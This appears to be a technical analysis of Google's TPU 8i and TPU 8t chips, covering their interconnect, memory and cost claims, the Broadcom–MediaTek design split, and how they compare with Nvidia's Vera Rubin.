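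These delays add up across a model's layers. Ibarra and colleagues describe how Google's programmers found that the software for mixture-of-experts models was running two collectives where one would do. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, merging them saved about 80 microseconds per layer, or 4.64 milliseconds per step across the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers. That is 40% of the time a TPU 8i needs to read 100 gigabytes of weights.

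On Ironwood, the SparseCores can handle collectives. Google designed them for recommendation models, which look up scattered entries in enormous tables, and later used them for collectives too as Transformers took over its workload. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) describes this as a way to run collectives in parallel with the TensorCores' calculations. This works well in training, where there is plenty of calculation to do during the exchange. During decode, each calculation is short and the next layer usually can't start until the exchange has finished, so the TensorCores spend much of that time waiting.

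The SparseCores are also poorly suited to small exchanges. Ibarra and colleagues report that offloading a collective to the SparseCores adds a fixed overhead, which can exceed the benefit when there is little data to combine. The Ironwood software now runs small collectives on the TensorCores instead. In tests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, this raised throughput by 2.7% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 5.7% with 128.

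TPU 8i replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with one Collectives Acceleration Engine, a circuit built for operations that combine results from several chips. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Google's talk at the August conference, attributes the time savings to the engine's position on the input and output die, next to the links that bring in data from other chips. The engine can combine partial results there without first sending them to a compute die or through HBM.

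According to Google, the engine cuts the on-chip delay of collectives by up to a factor of five. This doesn't include the time data spends travelling between chips. The effect on a whole step depends on how much of the step the on-chip delay took up before. If it was 20%, a fivefold cut reduces it to 4% of the original step time, and the chip completes 19% more steps per second. If it was 5%, the gain is about 4%. xpu.pub noted in April that Google had given no figure for the overall improvement.

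Removing the SparseCores, which TPU 8t keeps, also has a drawback. On Ironwood they also sort tokens by expert, so that the TensorCores can process each expert's tokens together. Ibarra and colleagues report that a better SparseCore routine for this sorting raised throughput by 12% over the first version. TPU 8i has to sort the tokens another way. Google promises that its compiler will handle the differences between the chips, so programs written for Ironwood will also run on TPU 8i, but routines hand-tuned for the SparseCores will need replacements.

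### The Boardfly network

TPU 8i has twice Ironwood's bandwidth between chips. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* gives 9.6 terabits per second for Ironwood, which is the total of six links at 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. If Google counts the new figure in the same way, a TPU 8i can transfer 1.2 terabytes per second in each direction. That is about a seventh of the speed at which it reads its own HBM.

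The messages chips exchange during text generation are small, so the number of chips each message passes through often matters more than bandwidth.

#### The torus

Ironwood's chips are connected in a three-dimensional grid called a 3D torus. Each chip is linked to its neighbour on either side in all three directions, and the two ends of every row are also linked, forming a ring. A message to a distant chip travels from neighbour to neighbour, and each link it crosses counts as one hop.

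On a ring, the farthest chip is half the circumference away, because a message can go round in either direction. Gupta and Mugazambi use this to work out the longest route in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, 1,024 in all:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

The comparison uses a fair shape for the torus. Google Cloud offers this arrangement to customers who rent 1,024 Ironwoods. Google builds its larger tori from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, and no other way of arranging 1,024 chips in such cubes makes the longest route between two chips shorter.

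#### Boards, groups and pods

Boardfly has three levels. The lowest is a board of four chips that link directly to one another and share 16 external connections.

Eight boards make a group of 32 chips. Copper cables connect each board directly to the other seven. Google assigns 11 of each board's 16 outside connections to these cables, so some pairs of boards must have more than one cable between them.

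Thirty-six groups make a pod. Each board has five connections left over, which gives a group 40 links to the rest of the pod, enough for a direct link to each of the other 35 groups. These links run through optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. Google can change which groups connect to each other by turning the mirrors instead of moving cables.

The longest route now has seven hops. A message may have to cross its own board to reach the chip with the right copper cable, follow the cable to another board in the group, and cross that board to reach the chip with the right optical link. The optical link, the fourth hop, takes the message to the destination group, where it may again have to cross the board where it arrives, follow a copper cable and cross the final board.

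This count works if every chip on a board has a direct link to the other three, but Google's descriptions of the board are inconsistent. The main text of Gupta and Mugazambi's article describes it as a ring, which would put opposite chips two hops apart, while a caption describes the four chips as "fully connected". The maximum of seven fits the caption better.

#### How much shorter the routes are

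Going from 16 hops to seven is a 56% reduction. Google claims this improves latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy work.

Boardfly shortens the average route less than it shortens the longest one. If messages go to all chips equally often and take the shortest path, they cross an average of eight links in the torus and between five and six in Boardfly, a reduction of about a third. Google can also connect a torus in a twisted pattern that lowers its average, but Gupta and Mugazambi's calculation is for the plain version. The longest route is still a reasonable measure because a collective operation finishes only when its slowest message arrives.

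Hops also differ in speed. Ibarra and colleagues say that, for small messages in mixture-of-experts models, the TPU torus often beats Nvidia's network, in which every message passes through a single switch. The hop count is therefore more useful for comparing two layouts of Google's own chips than for comparing TPUs with their competitors.

Boardfly can also carry more traffic at once when every chip sends data to every other, an advantage Google doesn't advertise. About half of that traffic has to cross from one half of the network to the other. Only 128 links connect the halves of the 1,024-chip torus when it is divided across its longest side, compared with at least 256 between two sets of 16 Boardfly groups, one for each pair of groups on opposite sides.

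The torus still suits training, where much of the communication runs in rings. Each chip passes data to its neighbour, and the torus provides those links, so TPU 8t keeps it. ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8i supports several layouts, not just Boardfly.

#### Why mixture-of-experts models gain most

A mixture-of-experts model chooses the experts for each token based on the text, so engineers can't know in advance which chips will need to communicate. In every layer that has experts, a token may have to go to the far side of the pod, and its result has to come back before the next layer can begin.

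DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers. If the token and its result always take the longest route, generating one token requires 58 × 2 × 16 = 1,856 consecutive hops in the torus and 812 in Boardfly. Real routes are shorter, but a few hops per message still add up to hundreds per token. A model without experts uses all its weights for every token and communicates in the same pattern each time, so engineers can place the parts that exchange data on neighbouring chips.

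A large pod also helps with uneven demand for experts. The chips that hold the most heavily used experts can become a bottleneck. StorageReview points out that an operator with more chips on one fast network can keep several copies of those experts and divide the tokens among the copies.

#### Why 1,152 chips count as 1,024

Thirty-six groups of 32 chips make 1,152, but Gupta and Mugazambi say that up to 1,024 are active. They don't explain the other 128, which equal four groups. Google probably keeps them as spares.

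An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes of 64 chips. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google chose this number so that a pod could run four jobs of 2,048 chips, which take up 128 cubes, and still have 16 cubes to replace any that fail. This reserve is one ninth of the pod, the same fraction as 128 of TPU 8i's 1,152 chips. In both designs, the optical switches can connect a spare in place of a failed part.

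Published totals for the pod differ because some include the spare chips. heise online counts all 1,152 chips and gets 332 terabytes of HBM. StorageReview counts only the 1,024 active chips and gets 295 terabytes, which better reflects the memory a program can use.

A TPU 8i pod has 1,152 chips, one eighth as many as the full Ironwood pod of 9,216. xpu.pub says that Google's inference pod has grown 4.5 times, which is correct if the starting point is 256 chips. That is the size of a Trillium pod and, as InfoQ (2025) reported, the smaller of two sizes in which Google planned to offer Ironwood. The reduction from 9,216 chips is unlikely to matter for inference, since a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs four TPU 8i chips to store it and perhaps a few hundred to run it quickly. A single training job, by contrast, can use many thousands of chips.

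### The host processors

A TPU gets its work from an ordinary processor, called the host. For a language model, the host turns the user's text into tokens, groups requests into batches and keeps track of where each request is. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks by using other programs, the host may also run those programs and pass on their results. The TPUs can sit idle waiting for the host.

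In Ironwood systems, one host with x86 (Intel-style) processors serves four TPUs. TPU 8i systems have one Axion, Google's own processor, for every two TPUs. All About Circuits describes Axion as a custom design based on Arm's Neoverse V2 processor core. Vahdat says Google also separates the processors' work so that each processor mostly uses the memory closest to it, which is faster than using memory attached to another processor.

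The host's work grows with the number of requests rather than with the size of the model, so a service that answers many short questions or runs many agents should benefit more than one that writes a few long documents. Google hasn't published a measurement of the benefit or disclosed how the Axion processors connect to the TPUs. xpu.pub takes the missing connection details as a sign that Google still uses PCIe, the standard connection inside servers, and argues that a faster link of Google's own could have improved throughput.

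### Google's claims about cost and power

In April, Vahdat promised 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood, without stating any conditions. He added that businesses could serve nearly twice as many customers for the same money. Gupta and Mugazambi qualified the claim in their technical article, giving the improvement as "up to" 80%, "particularly at low-latency targets for large MoE models" (MoE stands for mixture of experts). By November, Google Cloud's product page had dropped the "up to" but kept the condition about low latency and large MoE models.

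An 80% improvement means the same work costs 44% less. Memory bandwidth can explain only a small part of this. If reading memory were the only limit and both chips cost the same per hour, TPU 8i would do 17% more work per dollar. The rest would have to come from faster collectives, shorter routes, the larger SRAM, a narrower number format or a lower price per hour. This fits Google's condition, because those design changes matter most when a service spreads a mixture-of-experts model over many chips to answer quickly. Customers with smaller models, or with large batches that don't need quick answers, should expect less than 80%.

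Google hasn't said which model the claim is based on, how fast it generated text, how many chips it ran on or which number formats were used. Comparing 8-bit work on Ironwood with 4-bit work on TPU 8i would favour the new chip, though the lower precision might make the answers worse. Google also hasn't said whether it counted its own cost of running a chip or the price a customer pays. Its own cost is lower, and the ratio between the two generations may also depend on which figure it used.

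Google says TPU 8i delivers up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. It makes the same claim for TPU 8t and gives no wattage for either chip. Vahdat mentions controls that adjust power as demand changes, which may account for part of the improvement, but much of it could also come from the method of measurement. When Jouppi and colleagues compared earlier TPUs, they divided each chip's peak speed by the maximum power its cooling has to handle, though they acknowledged that measurements on real work would be better. TPU 8i's peak figure is 2.2 times Ironwood's, ignoring the difference in formats. If its maximum power is 10% higher, the same method gives twice the performance per watt, even if real services save much less energy.

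Software improvements make the baseline uncertain too. Ibarra and colleagues describe dozens of changes to the programs that run open-weight models on Ironwood, one of which raised throughput by 26% in a test with short prompts and long answers. A TPU 8i with current software would look better against an Ironwood with last year's software than against one with the same updates.

Their study, published in September, contains the first independent measurements of Ironwood's inference performance, but none for TPU 8i. It provides a baseline for checking Google's claim once outsiders can test the new chip. Ironwood cost about 18 cents per million tokens, counting both prompts and answers, when running Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers and delivering 100 tokens per second to each user. If the full 80% applied to that case, TPU 8i would do the same work for about 10 cents.

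## TPU 8t and the question of which company builds which chip

Google announced TPU 8t, its training chip, together with TPU 8i, but the two chips come from different design partners. Early press reports often mixed up which partner was responsible for which chip. Tan later cited the order in which the chips shipped as evidence of Broadcom's skill.

### Why Google made two chips

Gupta and Mugazambi attribute the split to the different needs of pre-training, post-training and serving. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Its speed is usually limited by arithmetic, as in prefill, while a serving chip spends much of its time waiting for memory or for other chips. A large SRAM helps with serving, but a training chip could use the same area for multipliers.

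Post-training follows pre-training and includes methods in which the model generates many answers and is trained using their scores. Google recommends TPU 8i for this stage, presumably because much of the work is generating text. The two chips are therefore not divided exactly between training and inference.

TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of HBM, with a bandwidth of 6,528 gigabytes per second. These figures suggest that it has six stacks of the same memory as TPU 8i, which has eight, since each stack would provide 36 gigabytes and roughly 1,080 gigabytes per second on both chips. TPU 8t has 12% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood and the same 128 megabytes of SRAM.

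TPU 8t's advantage is its arithmetic speed, which peaks at 12.6 petaFLOPS for 4-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi say the 4-bit format doubles the multipliers' throughput, so the 8-bit speed should be about 6.3 petaFLOPS, 37% more than Ironwood's. At its 4-bit peak, TPU 8t performs about 1,930 operations for every byte it reads from HBM, compared with about 1,170 for TPU 8i.

TPU 8t keeps Ironwood's SparseCores. Google rebalanced the vector unit, the circuit that handles the steps between matrix multiplications, so that more of its work runs at the same time as those multiplications. Data can move from storage to the chip's memory without passing through the host processor, which Google says makes storage access ten times as fast as on Ironwood.

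The pod is still a 3D torus, now with up to 9,600 chips, 384 more than Ironwood's. A full pod has about 2.1 petabytes of HBM and a 4-bit peak of 121 exaFLOPS. A separate data-centre network called Virgo can join more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 pods. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, Google's software can spread training over more than a million chips.

Google promises that TPU 8t will deliver up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, but doesn't name a model or a number format. TPU 8t's peak speed of 12.6 petaFLOPS is also about 2.7 times Ironwood's 4.6. Google may therefore be comparing 4-bit arithmetic on TPU 8t with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood, at a similar cost per chip. If so, a customer who trains in 8-bit numbers on both chips would gain much less.

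### Sunfish and Zebrafish

Gupta and Mugazambi name neither Broadcom nor MediaTek in their article. Journalists and analysts had to work out which chips the code names Sunfish and Zebrafish referred to. In spring 2026, much of the trade press reported that Broadcom was building TPU 8t under the name Sunfish and MediaTek was building TPU 8i under the name Zebrafish. StorageReview used the same pairing of names and chips in the title of its article on the announcement.

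A week after the announcement, the market research firm Counterpoint Research published the opposite assignment in *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026), which identifies Zebrafish as TPU 8t and MediaTek as Google's partner for it. *2Q26 results preview* (2026), a note from the Taiwanese broker KGI, also gives Zebrafish to MediaTek but calls the chip "TPU v8x", which leaves its purpose unclear. The reports agree that MediaTek builds Zebrafish and disagree only about which of Google's two chips it is.

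The confusion probably arose because analysts knew about MediaTek's project before Google said what each chip was for, and expected MediaTek, as the newcomer, to get the inference chip. MediaTek's (2026) transcript of its April investor call supports this explanation. In it, Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS, said that the customer's announcement the week before suggested MediaTek's chip was for training, and called this "a bit surprising".

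MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, replied that both chips could do the job and that "whether it's a T or I" was secondary. He neither confirmed nor corrected Lin's conclusion. MediaTek doesn't discuss its customers' designs, and on these calls it refers to Google only as a large American cloud company, so Tsai might have given the same answer whichever chip MediaTek was building.

Tan's statement in September that Broadcom was shipping TPU 8i ahead of MediaTek's TPU 8t is better evidence. Broadcom almost certainly knows which TPU it delivers. Tan had a commercial reason to exaggerate his company's lead, but not to swap the names of the chips, and Google would have noticed if he had. The dates also support his statement, because MediaTek shipped its first AI accelerator in September and so can't have supplied the TPU 8i chips that Broadcom reported for May to July.

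Several outside observers agree with Tan. The research firm TrendForce links MediaTek to TPU 8t in its coverage of MediaTek's April call. In November, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo described TPU 8i as a Broadcom design, according to *郭明錤：谷歌将明年博通设计TPU出货量下调20%，计划增加联发科份额* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 网易科技.

The other version was still circulating in November, when a Taiwanese investment analyst said that MediaTek was responsible for the inference chip and that the chip had entered mass production, according to the broadcaster 三立新聞網's *看好聯發科！第四季拉貨跳升 摩爾投顧蔡慶龍曝「關鍵數字」* (2026). MediaTek's chip had begun to ship by then, but Broadcom is in a better position than an outside analyst to know who supplies TPU 8i.

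The evidence supports Broadcom as the partner for TPU 8i and MediaTek for TPU 8t. The code names are slightly less certain. Counterpoint identifies TPU 8t as Zebrafish, which would make TPU 8i Sunfish by elimination.

### When TPU 8t began to ship

MediaTek gave investors four successive forecasts for its first AI accelerator. The company's financial quarters follow the calendar year, so the fourth runs from October to December.

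| Date | Expected revenue from AI chips | What MediaTek said about timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion in 2026 | On track |
| April 2026 | About $2 billion in the fourth quarter | On schedule for production |
| July 2026 | More than $2 billion in 2026 | Production to begin in the fourth quarter |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | First shipments made in September |

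Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025) gives the earliest figure. MediaTek (2026) described the July plan in its prepared remarks for its second-quarter call, and the Taipei Times (2026) also reported it as volume production in the fourth quarter. Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026) reports that Tsai disclosed the September shipments on 30 October.

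TPU 8t therefore began to ship in September 2026, if Counterpoint and Tan have identified the accelerator correctly. MediaTek called these "initial shipments", and the quantity was probably small. In *Shipped Chips*, the newsletter writer Sean (2026) concludes from MediaTek's accounts that most of the accelerators were still in stock at the end of the month. MediaTek's inventory had risen from 102 days' worth to 127 in a quarter.

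MediaTek's sales figures allow a rough estimate of its revenue from the TPU 8t chips shipped in September. MediaTek includes the accelerator in its Smart Edge Platforms division. In July it expected the division's revenue to grow by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage in the third quarter, but it grew by 20%, according to TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026). If TPU 8t accounted for all the growth above the forecast, the September shipments brought in roughly $300 million to $400 million. The true figure is probably lower, because TelecomLead attributes the growth to chips for PCs, tablets, cars and other devices.

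MediaTek's fourth quarter depends heavily on TPU 8t. At its assumed exchange rate, $2.5 billion is about 79 billion Taiwan dollars. The company expects its total revenue to rise by only 42 to 54 billion, so it must expect sales of its other products to fall. In the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, Liu's *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%* (2026) also attributes the forecast growth to accelerating shipments of AI chips. High-volume delivery of TPU 8t will remain a forecast until MediaTek reports on the quarter, which ends on 31 December.

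### Whether Broadcom's lead proves its skill

According to StatementDog's transcript, Tan brought up TPU 8t to illustrate "the major technology challenges" of such chips. He added that work on it began before work on TPU 8i.

Tan was right that Broadcom was ahead. On 31 July, MediaTek still expected to start production in the fourth quarter, but it made its first shipments in the month of his remarks. Broadcom made its first shipments between 4 May and 2 August, so its lead was between one and five months.

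Tan had good reason to mention it, because Broadcom had been Google's partner since the first TPU and investors could now see a competitor taking part of that business. On 31 July, MediaTek had raised its target share of the 2027 custom AI chip market from 10–15% to 15–20%. Liu (2026) wrote in August, in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges*, that MediaTek's reported TPU orders appeared to challenge Broadcom's position. Later in the same remarks, Tan listed the technologies in which he considers Broadcom strongest and called them "very deep moats for any competitor to cross".

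His argument depends on the claim that MediaTek started first. Tan gave no date for either project, and MediaTek gave none on its April call or in its July remarks, so nobody outside the three companies can calculate how long each chip took.

MediaTek's forecasts don't show a recent delay. Its revenue estimate for 2026 more than doubled in a year, and the September shipments came slightly before the production date announced in July. But a delay before October 2025 wouldn't appear in these figures. MediaTek also has an interest in reassuring investors, although it must report within months whether it earned the $2.5 billion.

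Counterpoint gives one hint of technical trouble. It lists modifications to a TPU's "SerDes I/O die", the kind of part MediaTek supplies for TPU 8t, among the topics in its full study for subscribers. Counterpoint doesn't specify in its published summary which TPU needed the changes or whether they caused a delay, and engineers often revise a new chip before production.

Even a long delay would not reliably show which partner is faster, because it could have other causes. Google designs an important part of TPU 8t itself, so it may be responsible for some of any delay. Its engineers may also have had to learn work they previously left to Broadcom. TSMC's capacity could have affected the dates too, or Google may have wanted the inference chip first. Tan's strongest argument is Broadcom's experience. Broadcom has taken one TPU after another into production, while TPU 8t is MediaTek's first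 AI accelerator, and that probably makes some difference to speed.

Kuo reported in November that Google had cut its planned 2027 volume of Broadcom-designed TPUs by 20% and intended to buy more of MediaTek's. According to 网易科技, the change came as Google reallocated its computing resources because of shortages in data-centre power and chip production. Google hasn't confirmed the cut. If Kuo is right, Broadcom's lead of a few months mattered less to Google than other considerations, probably including cost.

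### Who designs the chip and who buys the memory

For TPU 8i, Google uses a turnkey arrangement, in which Broadcom buys the HBM and sells Google the finished chip. Counterpoint Research estimates that Broadcom adds 15% to 20% to the cost of the memory.

For TPU 8t, Google designs the compute die and buys the HBM itself, while MediaTek provides the input/output (I/O) die. A Goldman Sachs analyst seemed to have the same division in mind on MediaTek's April call, when he asked whether the company could do "more than I/O die" for its next project. Tsai declined to discuss the customer's architecture but said that MediaTek would add more value in silicon and packaging.

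#### An illustrative calculation of the mark-up

Neither company publishes what it pays for HBM. The table uses an assumed price of $10 per gigabyte, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, and applies Counterpoint's range to the memory in each chip.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Cost of memory at $10 per GB | $2,160 | $2,880 |
| Mark-up at 15% | $324 | $432 |
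| Mark-up at 20% | $432 | $576 |
| Mark-up on 400,000 chips | $130 million to $173 million | $173 million to $230 million |
| Does Google pay it? | No, it buys the memory | Yes, to Broadcom |

Counterpoint expected about 400,000 TPU 8t chips to ship in 2026, so the table uses that number. At $20 per gigabyte, every dollar figure would double. A memory shortage therefore increases the mark-up Google pays in dollars, even if the percentage stays the same.

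This saving appears to be only part of Google's reason for working with MediaTek, though David Wu, a Counterpoint analyst, sees it as the main one. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood costs roughly $5,000 to make and sells for about $12,000, which leaves Broadcom a gross profit of about $7,000. If memory costs $10 per gigabyte, the mark-up on Ironwood's 192 gigabytes would be $288 to $384, or around 5% of that profit. At $20 per gigabyte, it would still be only about 10%. Most of Broadcom's profit comes from the rest of the chip, so Google could save more by designing the compute die itself and paying MediaTek for a smaller job.

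Google also left Broadcom the chip that has more memory, which is odd if Google mainly wanted to avoid the mark-up. It may have preferred to try the new arrangement on one chip before extending it.

Broadcom's accounts are consistent with a modest mark-up on memory. Adding 15% to 20% to the cost gives a gross margin of only 13% to 17%. On the September call, Thuener put the gross margin of Broadcom's whole semiconductor business at about 67% and said the growing memory content of XPUs was bringing it down. Reselling memory at such a small mark-up would have that effect.

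In return for the saving, Google must secure enough HBM in a shortage, pay for it earlier and get it to the packaging plant on time. It may also bear the loss if a package fails after the memory is attached. Broadcom's mark-up is partly compensation for taking on such work and risk.

MediaTek may still help with some of this. In its July remarks, the company said it creates value by "orchestrating" components such as memory and substrates for its customers. This could mean that it coordinates deliveries of memory that Google buys, which leaves some doubt about how completely the two companies' roles are divided. Google has not published the terms, and the claim that it buys the HBM for TPU 8t comes mainly from Counterpoint. MediaTek's chief financial officer, David Ku, said in April only that gross margins differ between projects because their business models differ.

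#### Comparing the two companies' sales

If the price of a MediaTek chip excludes memory, it covers less than the price of a Broadcom chip. In April, MediaTek expected about $2 billion from its accelerator in 2026, and Counterpoint expected about 400,000 chips. These forecasts imply a price of about $5,000 per chip, less than half of Epoch AI's median price for Ironwood. At the prices assumed above, memory alone cannot explain the gap. MediaTek's smaller share of the design work and lower profit could account for the rest, but an error in either forecast would change the implied price.

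MediaTek's revenue therefore understates its share of the chips Google receives, perhaps considerably. The company expects about $16 billion in 2027, which TelecomLead says is 20% of the market for custom AI accelerators. That percentage assumes a market of $80 billion, and Broadcom alone may sell more than that. Tan forecast about $115 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2027. If XPUs keep their 73% share of that revenue, they would bring in about $84 billion, and MediaTek's $16 billion would be 16% of the two companies' combined sales of custom accelerators.

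## Broadcom's claim that TPU 8i matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin

On the September call, Tan said TPU 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses the Vera Rubin GPU", according to StatementDog's transcript. He didn't say which model or number format the comparison used, or whether it was per chip, per rack or per dollar. He was more specific about OpenAI's Jalapeño, which he said beats Nvidia's older Grace Blackwell Ultra on performance per watt, latency and throughput.

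"Vera Rubin GPU" is a loose term too. Rubin is Nvidia's newest GPU, and Vera is the CPU that works with it. Nvidia sells them mainly as Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs.

Few people could have compared the two chips by then. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on 26 August that production shipments of Vera Rubin had begun earlier that month, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). TPU 8i therefore started to ship at about the same time or up to a few months earlier. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, took about a month to put Vera Rubin into production, half as long as they needed for Grace Blackwell.

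### The two chips on paper

The Rubin figures below come from Nvidia's specification page, except for the power, which is a press report.

| | TPU 8i | Rubin GPU | TPU 8i relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | Equal |
| HBM type | Probably HBM3E | HBM4 | One generation older |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 45% |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 35 petaFLOPS | 29% |
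| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | About 5 or 10 petaFLOPS | 17.5 petaFLOPS | 29% or 58% |
| Bandwidth between chips | 2.4 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 80% |
| Chips on one fast network | 1,024 | 72 | 14 times |
| Maximum power | Not published | 2,300 watts | Unknown |

The two chips have the same memory capacity, so they can hold the same number of conversations, but Rubin can serve each one faster. If the memory were full and nothing else limited speed, each user would get about 67 tokens per second from Rubin and 30 from TPU 8i.

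Most of this gap comes from the type of memory. An HBM4 stack has twice as many connections to the processor as an HBM3E stack. TPU 8i gets about 1.1 terabytes per second from each of its eight stacks, a typical speed for HBM3E, while Rubin gets 2.4.

Nvidia now lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, less than it originally promised. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the figure as 22 in January 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were struggling to reach the speeds Nvidia wanted and expected the first chips to come in closer to 20. The reduction slightly narrows Rubin's gap with TPU 8i.

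Nvidia advertises a higher 4-bit figure of 50 petaFLOPS for inference, but labels it a sparse rating, which counts operations the chip can skip because they involve zeros. The 35 petaFLOPS in the table is the dense rating, which counts only operations the chip performs. Google doesn't describe its 10.1 petaFLOPS as sparse, so the dense figure is the fairer comparison.

TPU 8i looks much more like Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, than Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin's 35 petaFLOPS is 3.5 times the speed of a Blackwell GPU, which puts Blackwell at 10 petaFLOPS, almost the same as TPU 8i. Blackwell's memory bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second is also close to TPU 8i's. If Tan meant that one TPU 8i can do the work of one Rubin, the specifications suggest he is wrong for most kinds of work.

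### Where TPU 8i could keep up

#### Fast answers from large models

Tan's claim is most plausible for a service that spreads a large model over many chips to answer quickly, because communication between chips then matters more than memory speed.

If 64 chips share Qwen3.5, each TPU 8i reads its part of the weights in 0.72 milliseconds and each Rubin in 0.32. If exchanging data between the chips takes another 2 milliseconds on either system, a step takes 2.72 milliseconds on TPU 8i and 2.32 on Rubin, and Rubin's lead shrinks from 123% to 17%. If TPU 8i completed its exchanges in 1.6 milliseconds instead, the two systems would take the same time. The 2 milliseconds is an assumption, but the example shows how a chip with less than half the bandwidth could match Rubin on this kind of work. Google designed TPU 8i's network and Collectives Acceleration Engine to shorten these delays.

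Nvidia also offers Groq 3 LPX, a rack of specialised inference chips that customers can add to Vera Rubin for very fast answers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the August call that the rack produces tokens very quickly but at a higher cost per token, and that most data centres would use Vera Rubin alone. For the most demanding services, TPU 8i therefore competes with Rubin and Groq chips together.

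#### The whole pod

A TPU 8i pod has 1,024 active chips, 14 times as many as a Vera Rubin rack. In total, the pod has 14 times the rack's memory, about six times its memory bandwidth and four times its dense 4-bit arithmetic throughput. These totals don't show that TPU 8i is the better chip, because a customer could match the pod's chip count by buying 14 racks.

A job that needs more than 72 chips has to use more than one Rubin rack, and between racks each Rubin's bandwidth drops from 3 terabytes per second to 0.45. TPU 8i's bandwidth also drops once data leaves a group of 32 chips. Each group has 40 links to the rest of the pod, or between 0.4 and 0.5 terabytes per second per chip if all of the chip's links run at the same speed. The pod therefore has no clear bandwidth advantage over a set of Nvidia racks. It may have shorter delays, because data travels directly between TPUs without passing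 through a separate network card.

This helps only some services, because one Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with two trillion one-byte weights and many conversations. An operator would need more than one rack for a single copy of such a model only if it wanted to run the model faster or spread its experts across more chips.

#### Output per watt

Power limits how many chips a data centre can run, so a slower chip can still be the better choice if it uses much less electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says that Nvidia raised Rubin's maximum power by 500 watts to 2,300. If Rubin draws that much, TPU 8i would match its memory bandwidth per watt at about 1,030 watts and its dense 4-bit arithmetic per watt at about 660. Google hasn't published TPU 8i's power draw, which is needed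 to check either comparison.

Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can power 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which allows 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. If every GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would be left for processors, networking and cooling, so Nvidia probably assumes that the GPUs run below their maximum power. Kress gave a slightly less favourable example of about 1.5 million GPUs at a planned 4.25-gigawatt site, or 2.8 kilowatts each. To match the site's memory bandwidth, a TPU data centre would have to run each TPU 8i and its share of the other equipment on 1.1 to 1.3 kilowatts.

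The companies' claims about their own progress favour Nvidia. Google promises that TPU 8i will deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt and up to 80% more performance per dollar. Nvidia promises that Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell GPUs, at a tenth of the cost per token. If both claims applied to the same work, Ironwood would have to be far ahead of the GB200 NVL72 for TPU 8i to match Vera Rubin. However, Nvidia's figures are for "highly interactive" use of one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, and the company says they may change. They probably compare the racks at a speed that the older one can barely reach, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for most customers.

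In August, Kress claimed an even larger gain, 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia's specification page lists a comparable figure, up to 35 times, only for Vera Rubin paired with Groq chips.

#### Google's own models

TPU 8i could also do better on Google's own Gemini models than on other companies' models. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Ironwood's multiplier grids are 256 cells wide, so a model with narrower matrices leaves some cells idle. Meta's Llama 3 8B can use at most half the grid in its attention calculations, which relate each token to earlier ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss can use at most a quarter. GPUs divide the work into smaller blocks, so they lose little efficiency on such models.

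Google can choose Gemini's dimensions to suit its chips. Tan made a similar point about custom chips in general, saying they perform as well as or better than GPUs on each customer's "particular LLM workloads". His claim about Vera Rubin can plausibly be read the same way, but outsiders can't easily test it because they can't run Gemini on hardware of their choice. Google should be able to compare the chips directly, since Kress listed Gemini among the models that run on Nvidia chips, but Tan didn't cite such a comparison.

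### Tests of Ironwood against Blackwell

The closest independent evidence comes from the InferenceX benchmark, which Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis ran on Ironwood in September 2026. They compared Ironwood with two Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and the newer B300. All three chips ran Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

The table shows the cost per million tokens. The first row is calculated from the study's throughput figures and estimated hourly costs, and the other two rows are as published.

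| Service level | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second for each user | 3.6 cents | 5.4 cents | 7.0 cents |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | 18.1 cents | 22.2 cents | 27.6 cents |
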